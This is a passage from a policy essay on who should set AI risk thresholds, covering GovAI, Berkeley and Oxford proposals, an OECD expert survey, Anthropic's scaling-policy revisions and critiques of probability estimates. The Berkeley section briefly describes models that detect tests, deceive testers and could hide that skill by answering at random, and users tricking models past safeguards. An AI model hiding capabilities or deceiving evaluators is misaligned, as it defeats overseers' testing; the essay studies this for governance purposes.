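Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve. Capability thresholds would remain the main basis for decisions. Risk thresholds would help set them, alongside expert judgment and engineering principles such as using several independent layers of protection. Companies could also check individual decisions directly against risk thresholds, in case a capability threshold is badly placed or out of date. A company might keep a capability threshold that appears to allow too much risk if the capability is very beneficial or there are good reasons to distrust the risk estimate.

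Treating the limit as one consideration among several is sensible given how fragile risk estimates are, but it weakens the case for having a threshold. The two arguments about discipline assume that a company cannot set the limit aside, yet a company that wants to release a model could emphasise the other considerations. A duty to notify the regulator would solve much of this problem, especially if the regulator could refuse permission, because the company could not ignore the number even though it would not decide the outcome.

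The paper calls regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds because it sees a conflict of interest in companies, as supporters of a legal ceiling do. Yet its three main recommendations are for companies, which it says should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. It only urges regulators to explore the area. This is probably because, in 2024, companies were already deciding whether to release powerful models, while regulators had barely begun to discuss limits and could not have relied on the estimates needed to enforce them. Practice by companies could produce the methods and data that regulators would need later. The paper discloses that one author's spouse owns equity in a frontier AI company, though its advice asked companies to do more than they were doing.

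If companies set capability thresholds first, their provisional choices may become permanent. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new legislation increasingly uses companies' safety frameworks to hold them accountable, for example through reporting requirements. So a company's own capability threshold can acquire legal weight before any government has said how much risk the threshold should allow. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) found that companies often applied their capability thresholds without a safety margin for errors in their tests or safeguards.

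### Berkeley's thresholds: how much a model helps an attacker

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, give the state a larger role, arguing that it should set the limits. In support, they cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model crosses one.

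Most of their thresholds are descriptions, such as a model that can copy itself. The numeric ones seldom measure yearly risk. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they would treat a model as intolerable if it raised an attacker's chance of success at any relevant stage of an attack by 25 percentage points. Researchers can estimate this increase with an uplift study, in which one group plans a fictitious attack using only the internet, another group also uses the model, and experts grade both sets of plans. On tests that compare results with those of human experts, a model reaches the threshold if it takes a novice halfway to expert level and the gain is at least ten points.

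Raman and colleagues chose these units because they consider the likelihood of a mass-casualty attack too uncertain to provide a clear limit. Their 25-point figure roughly matches a warning level that Anthropic had used in its tests, and is stricter than the company's "red line", at which a non-expert reaches expert level. Companies have tried similar units for cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues report that Magic, an AI developer, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI's first framework used a doubling of an attacker's productivity. OpenAI dropped this measure in a later version, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

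Measuring how much a model helps attackers can lead to a different conclusion from measuring risk. Suppose an attack has five independent stages, each with a 10% chance of success, so the whole attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance. A model that raised the chance at every stage to 16% would raise the chance for the whole attack to about 1 in 10,000. With five attempts a year, the model would exceed the invented state limit more than fourfold, although each stage rose by only six points. The 25-point rule would miss this case, though Raman and colleagues also tell evaluators to consider how capabilities combine, which might catch it.

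They are stricter about safeguards. In early 2025, they considered virtually all safeguards unreliable, because users could trick a model into ignoring its safeguards or remove them with further training. Some thresholds should therefore give the developer no credit for safeguards. Under that rule, the risk from the system in the worked example would stay at 4.5 in 10,000, and the developer could not release it.

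Their least certain figure concerns a model that deceives the people testing it. If a model can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, they suggest treating the risk as intolerable unless there is strong evidence that the model is aligned. The percentage measures a skill that deception requires, not the chance of harm. They also point out that a model could hide this skill by answering at random.

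### Oxford's tiers: a chance of a given harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to a true risk threshold. The memo came out of a meeting at Oxford of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Schuett, one of the GovAI authors, is among the fifteen people who wrote it. It proposes sorting AI systems into tiers defined as an "X% chance of Y harm", with safeguards for each tier. In its illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. It leaves the real figures to "public deliberation and governments, not private companies".

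Caputo and colleagues would use numbers only where the evidence can support them. Cybersecurity is a good candidate because organisations already report attacks, and because AI will probably break into weak systems before strong ones, giving analysts smaller incidents to learn from. The severity of losing control of an AI system is much harder to estimate, and damage to fundamental rights may not suit numbers at all. For harms like these, Caputo and colleagues would define tiers by scenarios, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial versions below it. They would base tiers on capabilities only as a last resort, whereas the GovAI paper makes capability thresholds the main basis for decisions. Caputo and colleagues trust capability tests less, partly because a test shows only the least a model can do.

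They also want a safety buffer below each boundary, as wide as the likely measurement error and wider for the most dangerous tiers. If the estimate in the worked example could be wrong by a factor of two, the developer would have to cut the added risk to 0.5 in 10,000, so its safeguards would have to remove about 89% of the increase instead of 80%.

The memo leaves open who should choose the safeguards. Under a "risk budget", companies would choose any combination that reduces the risk enough, which encourages them to find cheaper methods. A regulator could instead prescribe safeguards for each tier regardless of cost, such as strong protection against theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Caputo and colleagues think prescription might be better while the science is immature, or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost and risk. Prescription is also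 easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a required safeguard is in place without knowing how much risk it removes. Under a risk budget, somebody has to verify that figure because the company gets credit for it.

Governments would also help keep the estimates current. Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments, not AI companies, should survey malicious groups and judge what those groups could do with AI. A new group of attackers, or a new trick for evading safeguards, could move a released model into a higher tier even though the model had not changed. In the worked example, a rise from five attempts a year to ten would be enough. The developer could then restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it could not recall one whose weights it had published. A capability threshold for open release would therefore also need a buffer for future attackers.

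## The case for setting thresholds jointly

AI companies and governments each have only part of the knowledge needed to set a threshold. Neither knows much about how a disaster would affect different communities, and both have reasons to underestimate the risk. Some researchers therefore want panels to set thresholds, with members from governments, companies, universities, civil society and the communities most exposed to the risk.

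### Why no party should decide alone

A panel would bring in non-technical knowledge. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman and colleagues point out that infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford may be catastrophic elsewhere. A system that works badly for one group may also cause deep resentment in a country with a history of mistreating that group. AI engineers and intelligence officers are unlikely to know enough about either problem. The unit of harm is also open to dispute, because people may accept a different level of risk when harm is measured in deaths than when it is measured in quality of life. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend involving experts from outside AI, such as in environmental science and human rights.

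The argument from bias applies to governments as well as companies, since governments want the investment that AI brings. Caputo and colleagues also warn of regulatory capture, in which regulators or auditors come to serve the industry they oversee. On a panel, a campaigner could ask why a company's risk estimate fell just before a launch, and the company could ask the campaigner for evidence of danger. Such questioning helps against biases that only some members have, but does little about those they all share. Participants in an OECD and UK workshop on AI thresholds warned against groupthink for this reason.

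Companies could seek outside views without waiting for a panel. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* checks whether they ask the public or regulators how much risk is acceptable, and scores one developer zero because the reviewers found no evidence that it had asked either group. Ziosi and colleagues say affected members of the public should help work out criteria for acceptable risk, but they list turning that participation into concrete decisions as an unsolved problem.

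### The OECD survey

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of support for panels. In September and October 2024, the team from GovAI, Oxford and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) invited 379 people to take part: 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could skip any statement or answer "I don't know".

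Between 126 and 128 people responded to each of the five statements about who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |

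The statement favoring companies alone had the lowest average score in the survey, at −1.03. This result is in some tension with Koessler and colleagues' advice that companies should define risk thresholds first, although their paper did not say that companies should decide alone. Schuett co-wrote both that paper and the survey paper.

The −0.03 for governments and companies together probably reflects disagreement among respondents rather than indifference. Schuett and colleagues list the five statements that drew the most "neither agree nor disagree" answers, and the fifth drew 21.7%. The statement about governments and companies is not on that list, so most people who answered it must have taken a side. Its example was governments setting outer bounds while companies set individual thresholds, which is close to how several proposals for state-set limits would work.

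Respondents also wanted many groups to contribute. They gave the highest rating to input from academic and research institutions (1.43), followed by civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04). Input from the general public scored only 0.66, and some participants doubted that the public, including the people most affected, had enough technical knowledge to contribute much. This objection is stronger against asking the public to estimate how likely a disaster is than against asking how much risk they would accept.

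### Enforcement without an automatic ban

Respondents strongly agreed that thresholds should be enforceable by government authorities (1.46) and that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system had exceeded them (1.56, the highest average in the survey). They agreed less strongly that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers (0.62), and 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement.

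Respondents were evenly divided on a strict rule against deploying a system that exceeds a risk threshold. They rated the statement that exceeding a threshold should *not* be part of a strict decision rule, because current methods of estimating risk are unreliable. The average answer was 0.00, and the statement is not on the list of those with the most neutral answers. The result is hard to interpret because someone who opposed a strict rule for a different reason, such as the benefits lost under a ban, could not express that view clearly by agreeing or disagreeing.

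Other answers suggest that the difficulty of estimating probabilities was a large part of the problem. Respondents agreed that the lack of reliable methods makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.23). Yet they supported pausing development and deployment when a system crosses a red line (1.27), which can be identified without estimating a probability. They favoured further scrutiny before deployment for a system that exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). The experts therefore seem to have accepted compulsory stops in principle, but many did not want an uncertain estimate to trigger one.

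They did support much of the structure that older industries use. They agreed that some level of risk should count as unacceptable (1.25), that different harms need different limits (1.22), and that companies between the upper and lower limits should follow the ALARP principle (0.90). They moderately supported basing the limits on expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral on average about basing them on the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving (−0.02).

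*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports comments from another group of experts that help explain the demand for enforcement. Several stressed legally defined red lines and third-party evaluation. Multiple experts doubted that companies under competitive pressure would halt development after breaching a threshold. Including companies on the panel that sets thresholds would not remove that pressure, since a company could help set a limit and later want to break it.

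### Where the private sector differed

Schuett and colleagues report five statements on which respondents from the private sector differed clearly from everyone else.

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Open models should have separate thresholds | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Companies should notify an independent public body when a system exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
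| Limitations of model tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

The last row is the most relevant to the proposal to derive capability thresholds from a state-set number. Respondents outside the private sector moderately supported the idea, while those inside it were neutral on average. We can't tell from the survey whether AI developers objected, because "private sector" also covers consultancies and other businesses.

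None of the five differences concerns who should set thresholds, but the comparison is too small to establish that industry broadly shares the enthusiasm for panels. Only about 25 of the people who gave their sector worked in private business. The published averages would also fit even smaller groups of 12 private-sector respondents and 33 others, since each private-sector figure is a multiple of 1/12 and each of the others is a multiple of 1/33. A comparison this small could easily have missed a moderate disagreement.

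### How far the survey supports panels

The respondents were probably inclined to favour panels. The OECD network brings together experts from government, business, academia and civil society to advise on AI policy, so its members were in effect being asked whether people like them should set the limits. About two-thirds of those who gave a country lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada. The survey is good evidence of what people in Western AI policy circles thought in late 2024, before most of the recent legislation, but weaker evidence of what the people most exposed to AI risks want.

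Only 116 of the 166 participants (about 70%) completed the survey, and the team's diagram lists 55 who did not, which would make the total 171. The dropout could also have skewed the results if people who disliked the idea of thresholds were more likely to give up. Four participants complained that the fixed answers did not suit people who disagreed with the survey's assumptions.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that some of the wording was ambiguous. "Enforceable", for instance, could describe a quality of the threshold itself or a legal power that governments should have. The statements about who should decide also referred to thresholds in general, so respondents could not say that they wanted a panel to set capability thresholds, where technical knowledge matters most, but an elected government to decide how many deaths to risk.

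The word "solely" causes a bigger problem. Respondents could reject thresholds set solely by governments or endorse panels that include governments, but the survey did not offer the option of a government that decides after consulting everyone else, which is how democratic governments usually make regulations. The high scores for input from academics, civil society and companies are compatible with that option, so the −0.42 for governments alone is weak evidence against governments making the final decision.

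The survey also had no question about whether thresholds were desirable, or for which problems. Schuett and colleagues say this omission may have implied that thresholds were desirable. In written comments, some participants questioned whether thresholds suit advanced AI at all, given the difficulty of measuring against them. The averages can show which kinds of threshold respondents preferred, but not how many respondents would have preferred none.

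### The public consultation

The same project included a consultation on the OECD's website between July and October 2024, meant to collect views that the survey had missed. The OECD advertised it by email and on LinkedIn, and participants had to log in through a service such as Google or create an account. Of the 45 participants, at least three had also taken part in the survey. Several were specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, so the responses are weak evidence of wider public opinion.

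OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* listed six open questions, none about who should set the thresholds. The closest was about how "governments or companies" could identify them, and it did not mention panels. Twelve participants nevertheless stressed assessment by experts, and eight stressed public consultation. Thirteen discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, though one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The consultation supports broad involvement, but it gives no reason to prefer a decision by a panel to one by a government that has consulted a panel.

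### What happens when members disagree

The survey's statement about panels left out how they would reach a decision, and the method can greatly change the limit. In an invented example, five members propose different ceilings on the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The company proposes 1 in 1,000, the government 1 in 10,000, the scientist 1 in 100,000, the campaigner 1 in a million, and the representative of affected people 1 in 10 million. The table compares three ways of combining these proposals, first as given and then with one member's proposal or one seat changed.

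| Method | Original proposals | Company proposes 1 in 100 | Second company replaces affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest proposal | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Middle proposal (median) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average (mean) | 1 in 4,500 | About 1 in 500 | About 1 in 2,400 |

Taking the average is a poor method because one member can raise the ceiling ninefold by exaggerating. The median is less sensitive to exaggeration, but it depends on who sits on the panel. Giving one seat to a second company, which also proposes 1 in 1,000, raises the ceiling tenfold. Adopting the strictest proposal in effect lets the most cautious member decide.

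A panel could instead keep talking until everybody agrees. Discussion may change minds, especially if members disagree about facts rather than values, but requiring unanimity gives each member a veto. If companies may release models until the panel agrees, a company that dislikes the likely limit gains by prolonging the discussion. If the law forbids release until then, campaigners who want no release have the same incentive. Somebody outside the panel, in practice usually a legislature, has to choose which rule applies in the meantime.

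International work on thresholds has been slow. Jackson and colleagues found in January 2026, more than a year and a half after the Seoul summit, that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a structured process for creating panels may be essential, but leave its design to future work.

### Whether a panel is an alternative to the state

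The closest real test is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The stakeholders included model providers, academics and civil society organisations. The process was much broader than in most proposals for panels, but the participants did not have equal power. The Commission says its AI Office appointed the experts who chaired the working groups, and model providers had a dedicated workshop.

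Critics thought the companies had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated and concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. The groups also prepared a complaint about conflicts of interest at the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting (Euronews, 2025). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end. These critics wanted stricter rules, but Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, also told the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that model providers had "obtained important concessions".

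Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the drafting process as inclusive, though even they said that its speed and the technical knowledge required made it hard to take part. A large company can assign several specialists to follow every draft, while a small charity may have one person who also has other work. A panel that gave each group one vote would still need to pay for staff and expert advice for the smaller groups, which would otherwise be voting on material they had not had time to study.

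The code also shows how much power a government keeps when it convenes others. According to the European Commission, it can fine companies that break the underlying law, and its AI Office reviews the code at least every two years and may propose updates. A panel would need similar support to have legal force, because only a state could compel a company to respect the number its members agreed on. Without that support, the panel could only advise, and a company could ignore its limit as it can now ignore its own voluntary limits.

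A panel with binding powers is best understood as a form of state authority, though letting it decide could still be very different from letting a minister decide. In a criminal trial, for example, the state summons the jurors and enforces their verdict, but officials do not choose the verdict. A threshold panel could have similar independence if the law fixed its membership and voting rule in advance, protected members from dismissal, and required the regulator to apply the result. If the government could choose the members freely and reject the number they set, it would in effect be setting the threshold itself after consulting the panel.

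Some proposals that involve many groups divide the work among them instead of having them make one decision together. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assigns rule-setting to governments and frontline risk management to businesses, while the public reports problems and takes part in oversight. Raman and colleagues would have the state set the limits and have researchers and civil society evaluate how severe society-wide harms are. This division uses much of the knowledge that a panel would bring together, and voters know which government to blame if the limit proves too loose. It offers less protection when that government is eager for the technology to succeed.

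## What AI developers have asked governments to decide

A company can ask for regulation without asking a government to decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, it can ask for a law that requires developers to publish their safety plans or lets officials block a dangerous model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. He proposed tests for dangerous abilities but no maximum probability of disaster. Anthropic has since asked for government power to block releases. Neither company has included a maximum probability of disaster in its own safety framework, nor have Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta or xAI.

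### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy set out "AI safety levels", modelled loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could not meet the safeguards for the next level. The policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model, but set no numeric limit on its probability. Before Anthropic released a model at the third level, experts would have to test it thoroughly and find no risk of catastrophe. Taken literally, this requirement set the limit at zero risk. But Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on a model's abilities, so no test could show that a model met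 the limit.

Only later did Anthropic describe its original scaling policy as a limit on risk. The second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) calls the original a promise to withhold potentially catastrophic models unless they had safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic itself would judge what was acceptable. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an early reply to the UK government, the company said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

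Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could not use rivals' dangerous models to justify its own, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting government authorities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, found that the second version of the policy widened this exception.

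Under the wider exception, in a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate, to reduce the risk "to acceptable levels". This comes close to asking a state to limit risk itself. But Anthropic would ask only after a rival had behaved recklessly, and the footnote does not specify whether the company or the government would decide what was acceptable.

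### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In a post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said its capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Two weeks earlier, in a note on whether its latest model could automate AI research, Anthropic (2026) had complained that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

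Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but its results were too unclear to make a strong public case. It also found that governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which said that securing a model's weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

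Version 3.0 therefore separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause but kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could relax them if rivals fell short, but now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

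Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this division and justifies it by a collective-action problem, since the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

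Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful developer adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and its rivals together add 3 in 10,000. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls from 4 to 3 in 10,000, unless the pause makes the rivals more dangerous. For example, its customers and researchers could move to them, and its safety research could stop. The pause does net harm only if such effects raise the rivals' risk by more than a third. If the careful developer added only 0.1 in 10,000, a rise of about 3% would be enough. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for a company that adds very little risk, and it depends on the company judging its own contribution honestly. The policy doesn't estimate how much a pause would change rivals' behaviour.

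Williams and Freund think a pause would also have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to solve the collective-action problem. A published report that calls the risk unacceptably high but defends the release would not have the same effect. They still came to view the rewrite more favourably than they had at first, partly because the old promise had always been conditional and they doubted Anthropic would have kept it. They also accept that the old thresholds gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one, since doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

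Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such models can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It also remains free to pause in other circumstances.

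The policy now treats catastrophe less numerically. Version 3.4 uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as an example, and leaves legal definitions to separate documents. The company has replaced its promise about acceptable levels of risk with a risk report, published every three to six months. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, but need not give a probability. The chief executive and a senior safety officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the company's board and an outside trust must also approve the report.

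### A judge without a number

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry give outsiders a larger role. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers, deciding which of them must submit safety arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. At the lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic also recommends that countries that turn the recommendations into law try to agree on standards of evidence. Until then, auditors and standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary schemes.

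This would give the third parties much of the authority that a risk threshold gives a regulator, because whoever judges the arguments must decide what "significantly" means. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000, one reviewer might focus on the 50% increase and another on the small absolute change. A numeric limit would settle the question before the developer had a finished model to defend. Anthropic acknowledges that people may differ widely on what good risk assessment is, but it prefers flexibility because it cannot yet specify which tests or safeguards future models will need.

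In June 2026 Anthropic asked for more state power in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with proposals ranging from openness and outside testing to letting officials "block or deter dangerous deployments". This summary gives no probability at which a deployment becomes dangerous. In the longer *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) mainly addresses the US federal government and says it is more confident about some parts than others. Digital Applied's *Anthropic's AI Policy Blueprint* (2026), a guide for businesses, reports that the proposals would make outside testing mandatory above a compute threshold of 10^25 training operations. Under a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk.

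These requests go some way towards answering Williams and Freund, who had argued earlier in the year that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if, as its own reasoning implied, only regulation can solve the collective-action problem. Anthropic also had other reasons to publish in June. TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court, preparing to sell shares to the public and watching Congress negotiate over whether to override state AI laws. Because Anthropic already tests its models and publishes risk reports, it would probably also find such rules cheaper to follow than some rivals would. That is a reason to look closely at who would set the standard for blocking a model, though it does not make the request insincere.

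### What the other frameworks leave to the company

At Seoul in 2024, companies agreed to set thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate". SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, later reviewed twelve companies' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each company from 0% (no evidence) to 100% (the highest standard). The table shows the six developers' scores on three criteria.

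| Company | Describes the harm or risk it will not accept | Attaches a probability to it | Seeks guidance on it from regulators or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Even the 10% scores are generous. Meta received partial credit for hoping to encourage research on "the quantification of risks and benefits", and OpenAI for defining severe harm, but neither stated a probability. Google DeepMind scored 10% for guidance because it mentioned research and information from industry forums, not because it asked a regulator.

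The companies are more willing to describe a disaster than to set an acceptable probability for it. Meta lists outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI sets a harm threshold for deliberate misuse, at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind declines to attach "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to its thresholds for misaligned systems because it considers them exploratory.

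Companies usually keep the final decision for themselves. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Microsoft places its framework under its ordinary corporate governance, with internal audits, and promises to publish information about each model's abilities, test results and risk classification. Companies mostly offer governments information, sometimes only at their own discretion. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but six months later its framework said only that the company "may notify" them.

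The scores are limited evidence of what companies want from governments. Anthropic received zero for seeking guidance, although it had promised in its footnote to press for regulation under certain conditions. The score is fair, because asking a government to reduce risk is different from asking it how much risk to accept. But companies usually ask legislators for things in hearings and private meetings, so a zero does not show that a company has never asked. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have signed the Paris Call of November 2026, in which they promise some outside testing but set no common risk limits.

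### The industry body's reasons for waiting

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, explained in February 2025 why it preferred capability thresholds for now. AI developers lack the accident data and known failure modes that aviation regulators rely on. Their models also have many legitimate and harmful uses, so the danger depends on how people and institutions respond to a model, which is difficult to predict.

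The Forum's second reason concerns values. Setting a risk threshold means deciding how to trade safety against benefits, and the Forum says this should follow "a multilateral discussion involving stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle". The discussion would be among developers, the companies that deploy their models, and regulators. The Forum doesn't say who should choose the number if they disagree. It accepts that risk thresholds could become a more direct basis for decisions "if and when robust estimation methods are available".

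The two reasons justify different delays. A regulator cannot check a model against a limit until somebody can estimate the model's risk, but even before then, a society can discuss how much risk it would accept. Delaying that discussion until methods improve would waste time, and companies might need an answer just as the better methods arrive.

### A limit for everyone, or a decision deferred

The companies may take this position because they would accept a strict limit if it also bound their rivals, an explanation that Anthropic's documents directly support. Other companies' frameworks also reflect concern about competitors. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify releasing a model because it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. SaferAI's reviewers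 warn that such rules could let standards slip across the industry, because one company's weaker safeguards would lower the baseline for the rest. A common legal limit could prevent this if it applied to each model's total risk, but a limit on risk relative to rivals' models would have the same problem.

Companies that mainly wanted a common limit, however, would probably propose one, or at least ask governments to choose it. Anthropic has asked for a common judge and for power to block releases. The other five frameworks contain little evidence that their developers have asked for even that much.

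The less flattering explanation is that the companies are deferring a decision they could already make public. A developer can state the probability of catastrophe it would accept without its rivals' cooperation. It could give two figures, one that applies if rivals carry on regardless and a lower one that applies if the law binds everybody. Anthropic's policy already has separate columns for its own plans and for the industry, and the company could put a figure in each. Risk is hard to estimate, but that only partly excuses the companies, because a company that concludes that a model's benefits justify its risks must have at least a rough idea of how likely a catastrophe is.

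A company that published a figure, though, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, would look worse than a rival that accepted a higher risk and said nothing. The company might also take on a legal risk, because California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks, and a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. The fine is small for companies of this size, so embarrassment is probably the stronger deterrent.

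The collective-action problem is a good reason for a company not to pause alone, but a much weaker reason to keep its risk tolerance secret. A government could remove most of the disadvantage of disclosing first by requiring every large developer to publish its risk tolerance as a number on the same day. It could do this before it is ready to set its own limit, and the figures would show how much the companies differ.

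## The case against probability thresholds

Requiring companies to publish the risk they would accept assumes that the probability of a catastrophe can be estimated on a sound basis. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think there is no such basis for the worst AI disasters. If they are right, a government's number is no better founded than a company's, and neither should be used to decide whether a developer may release a model.

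### No reference class, theory or track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor say that a state should not limit freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", so officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain where it came from. Forecasters can justify an estimate with past cases, a theory or their own track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can justify an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI.

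Insurers can price a driver's risk because they have records of many similar drivers. Those records are the reference class, the set of past events a forecaster uses to calculate a frequency. Choosing the class always involves some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction by AI, the reference classes forecasters have tried include animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

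A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to work out how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which takes extinction seriously, concedes that there is no standard method for calculating its probability. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%.

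Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions does not justify trusting forecasters who cannot explain an estimate, because it would not reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

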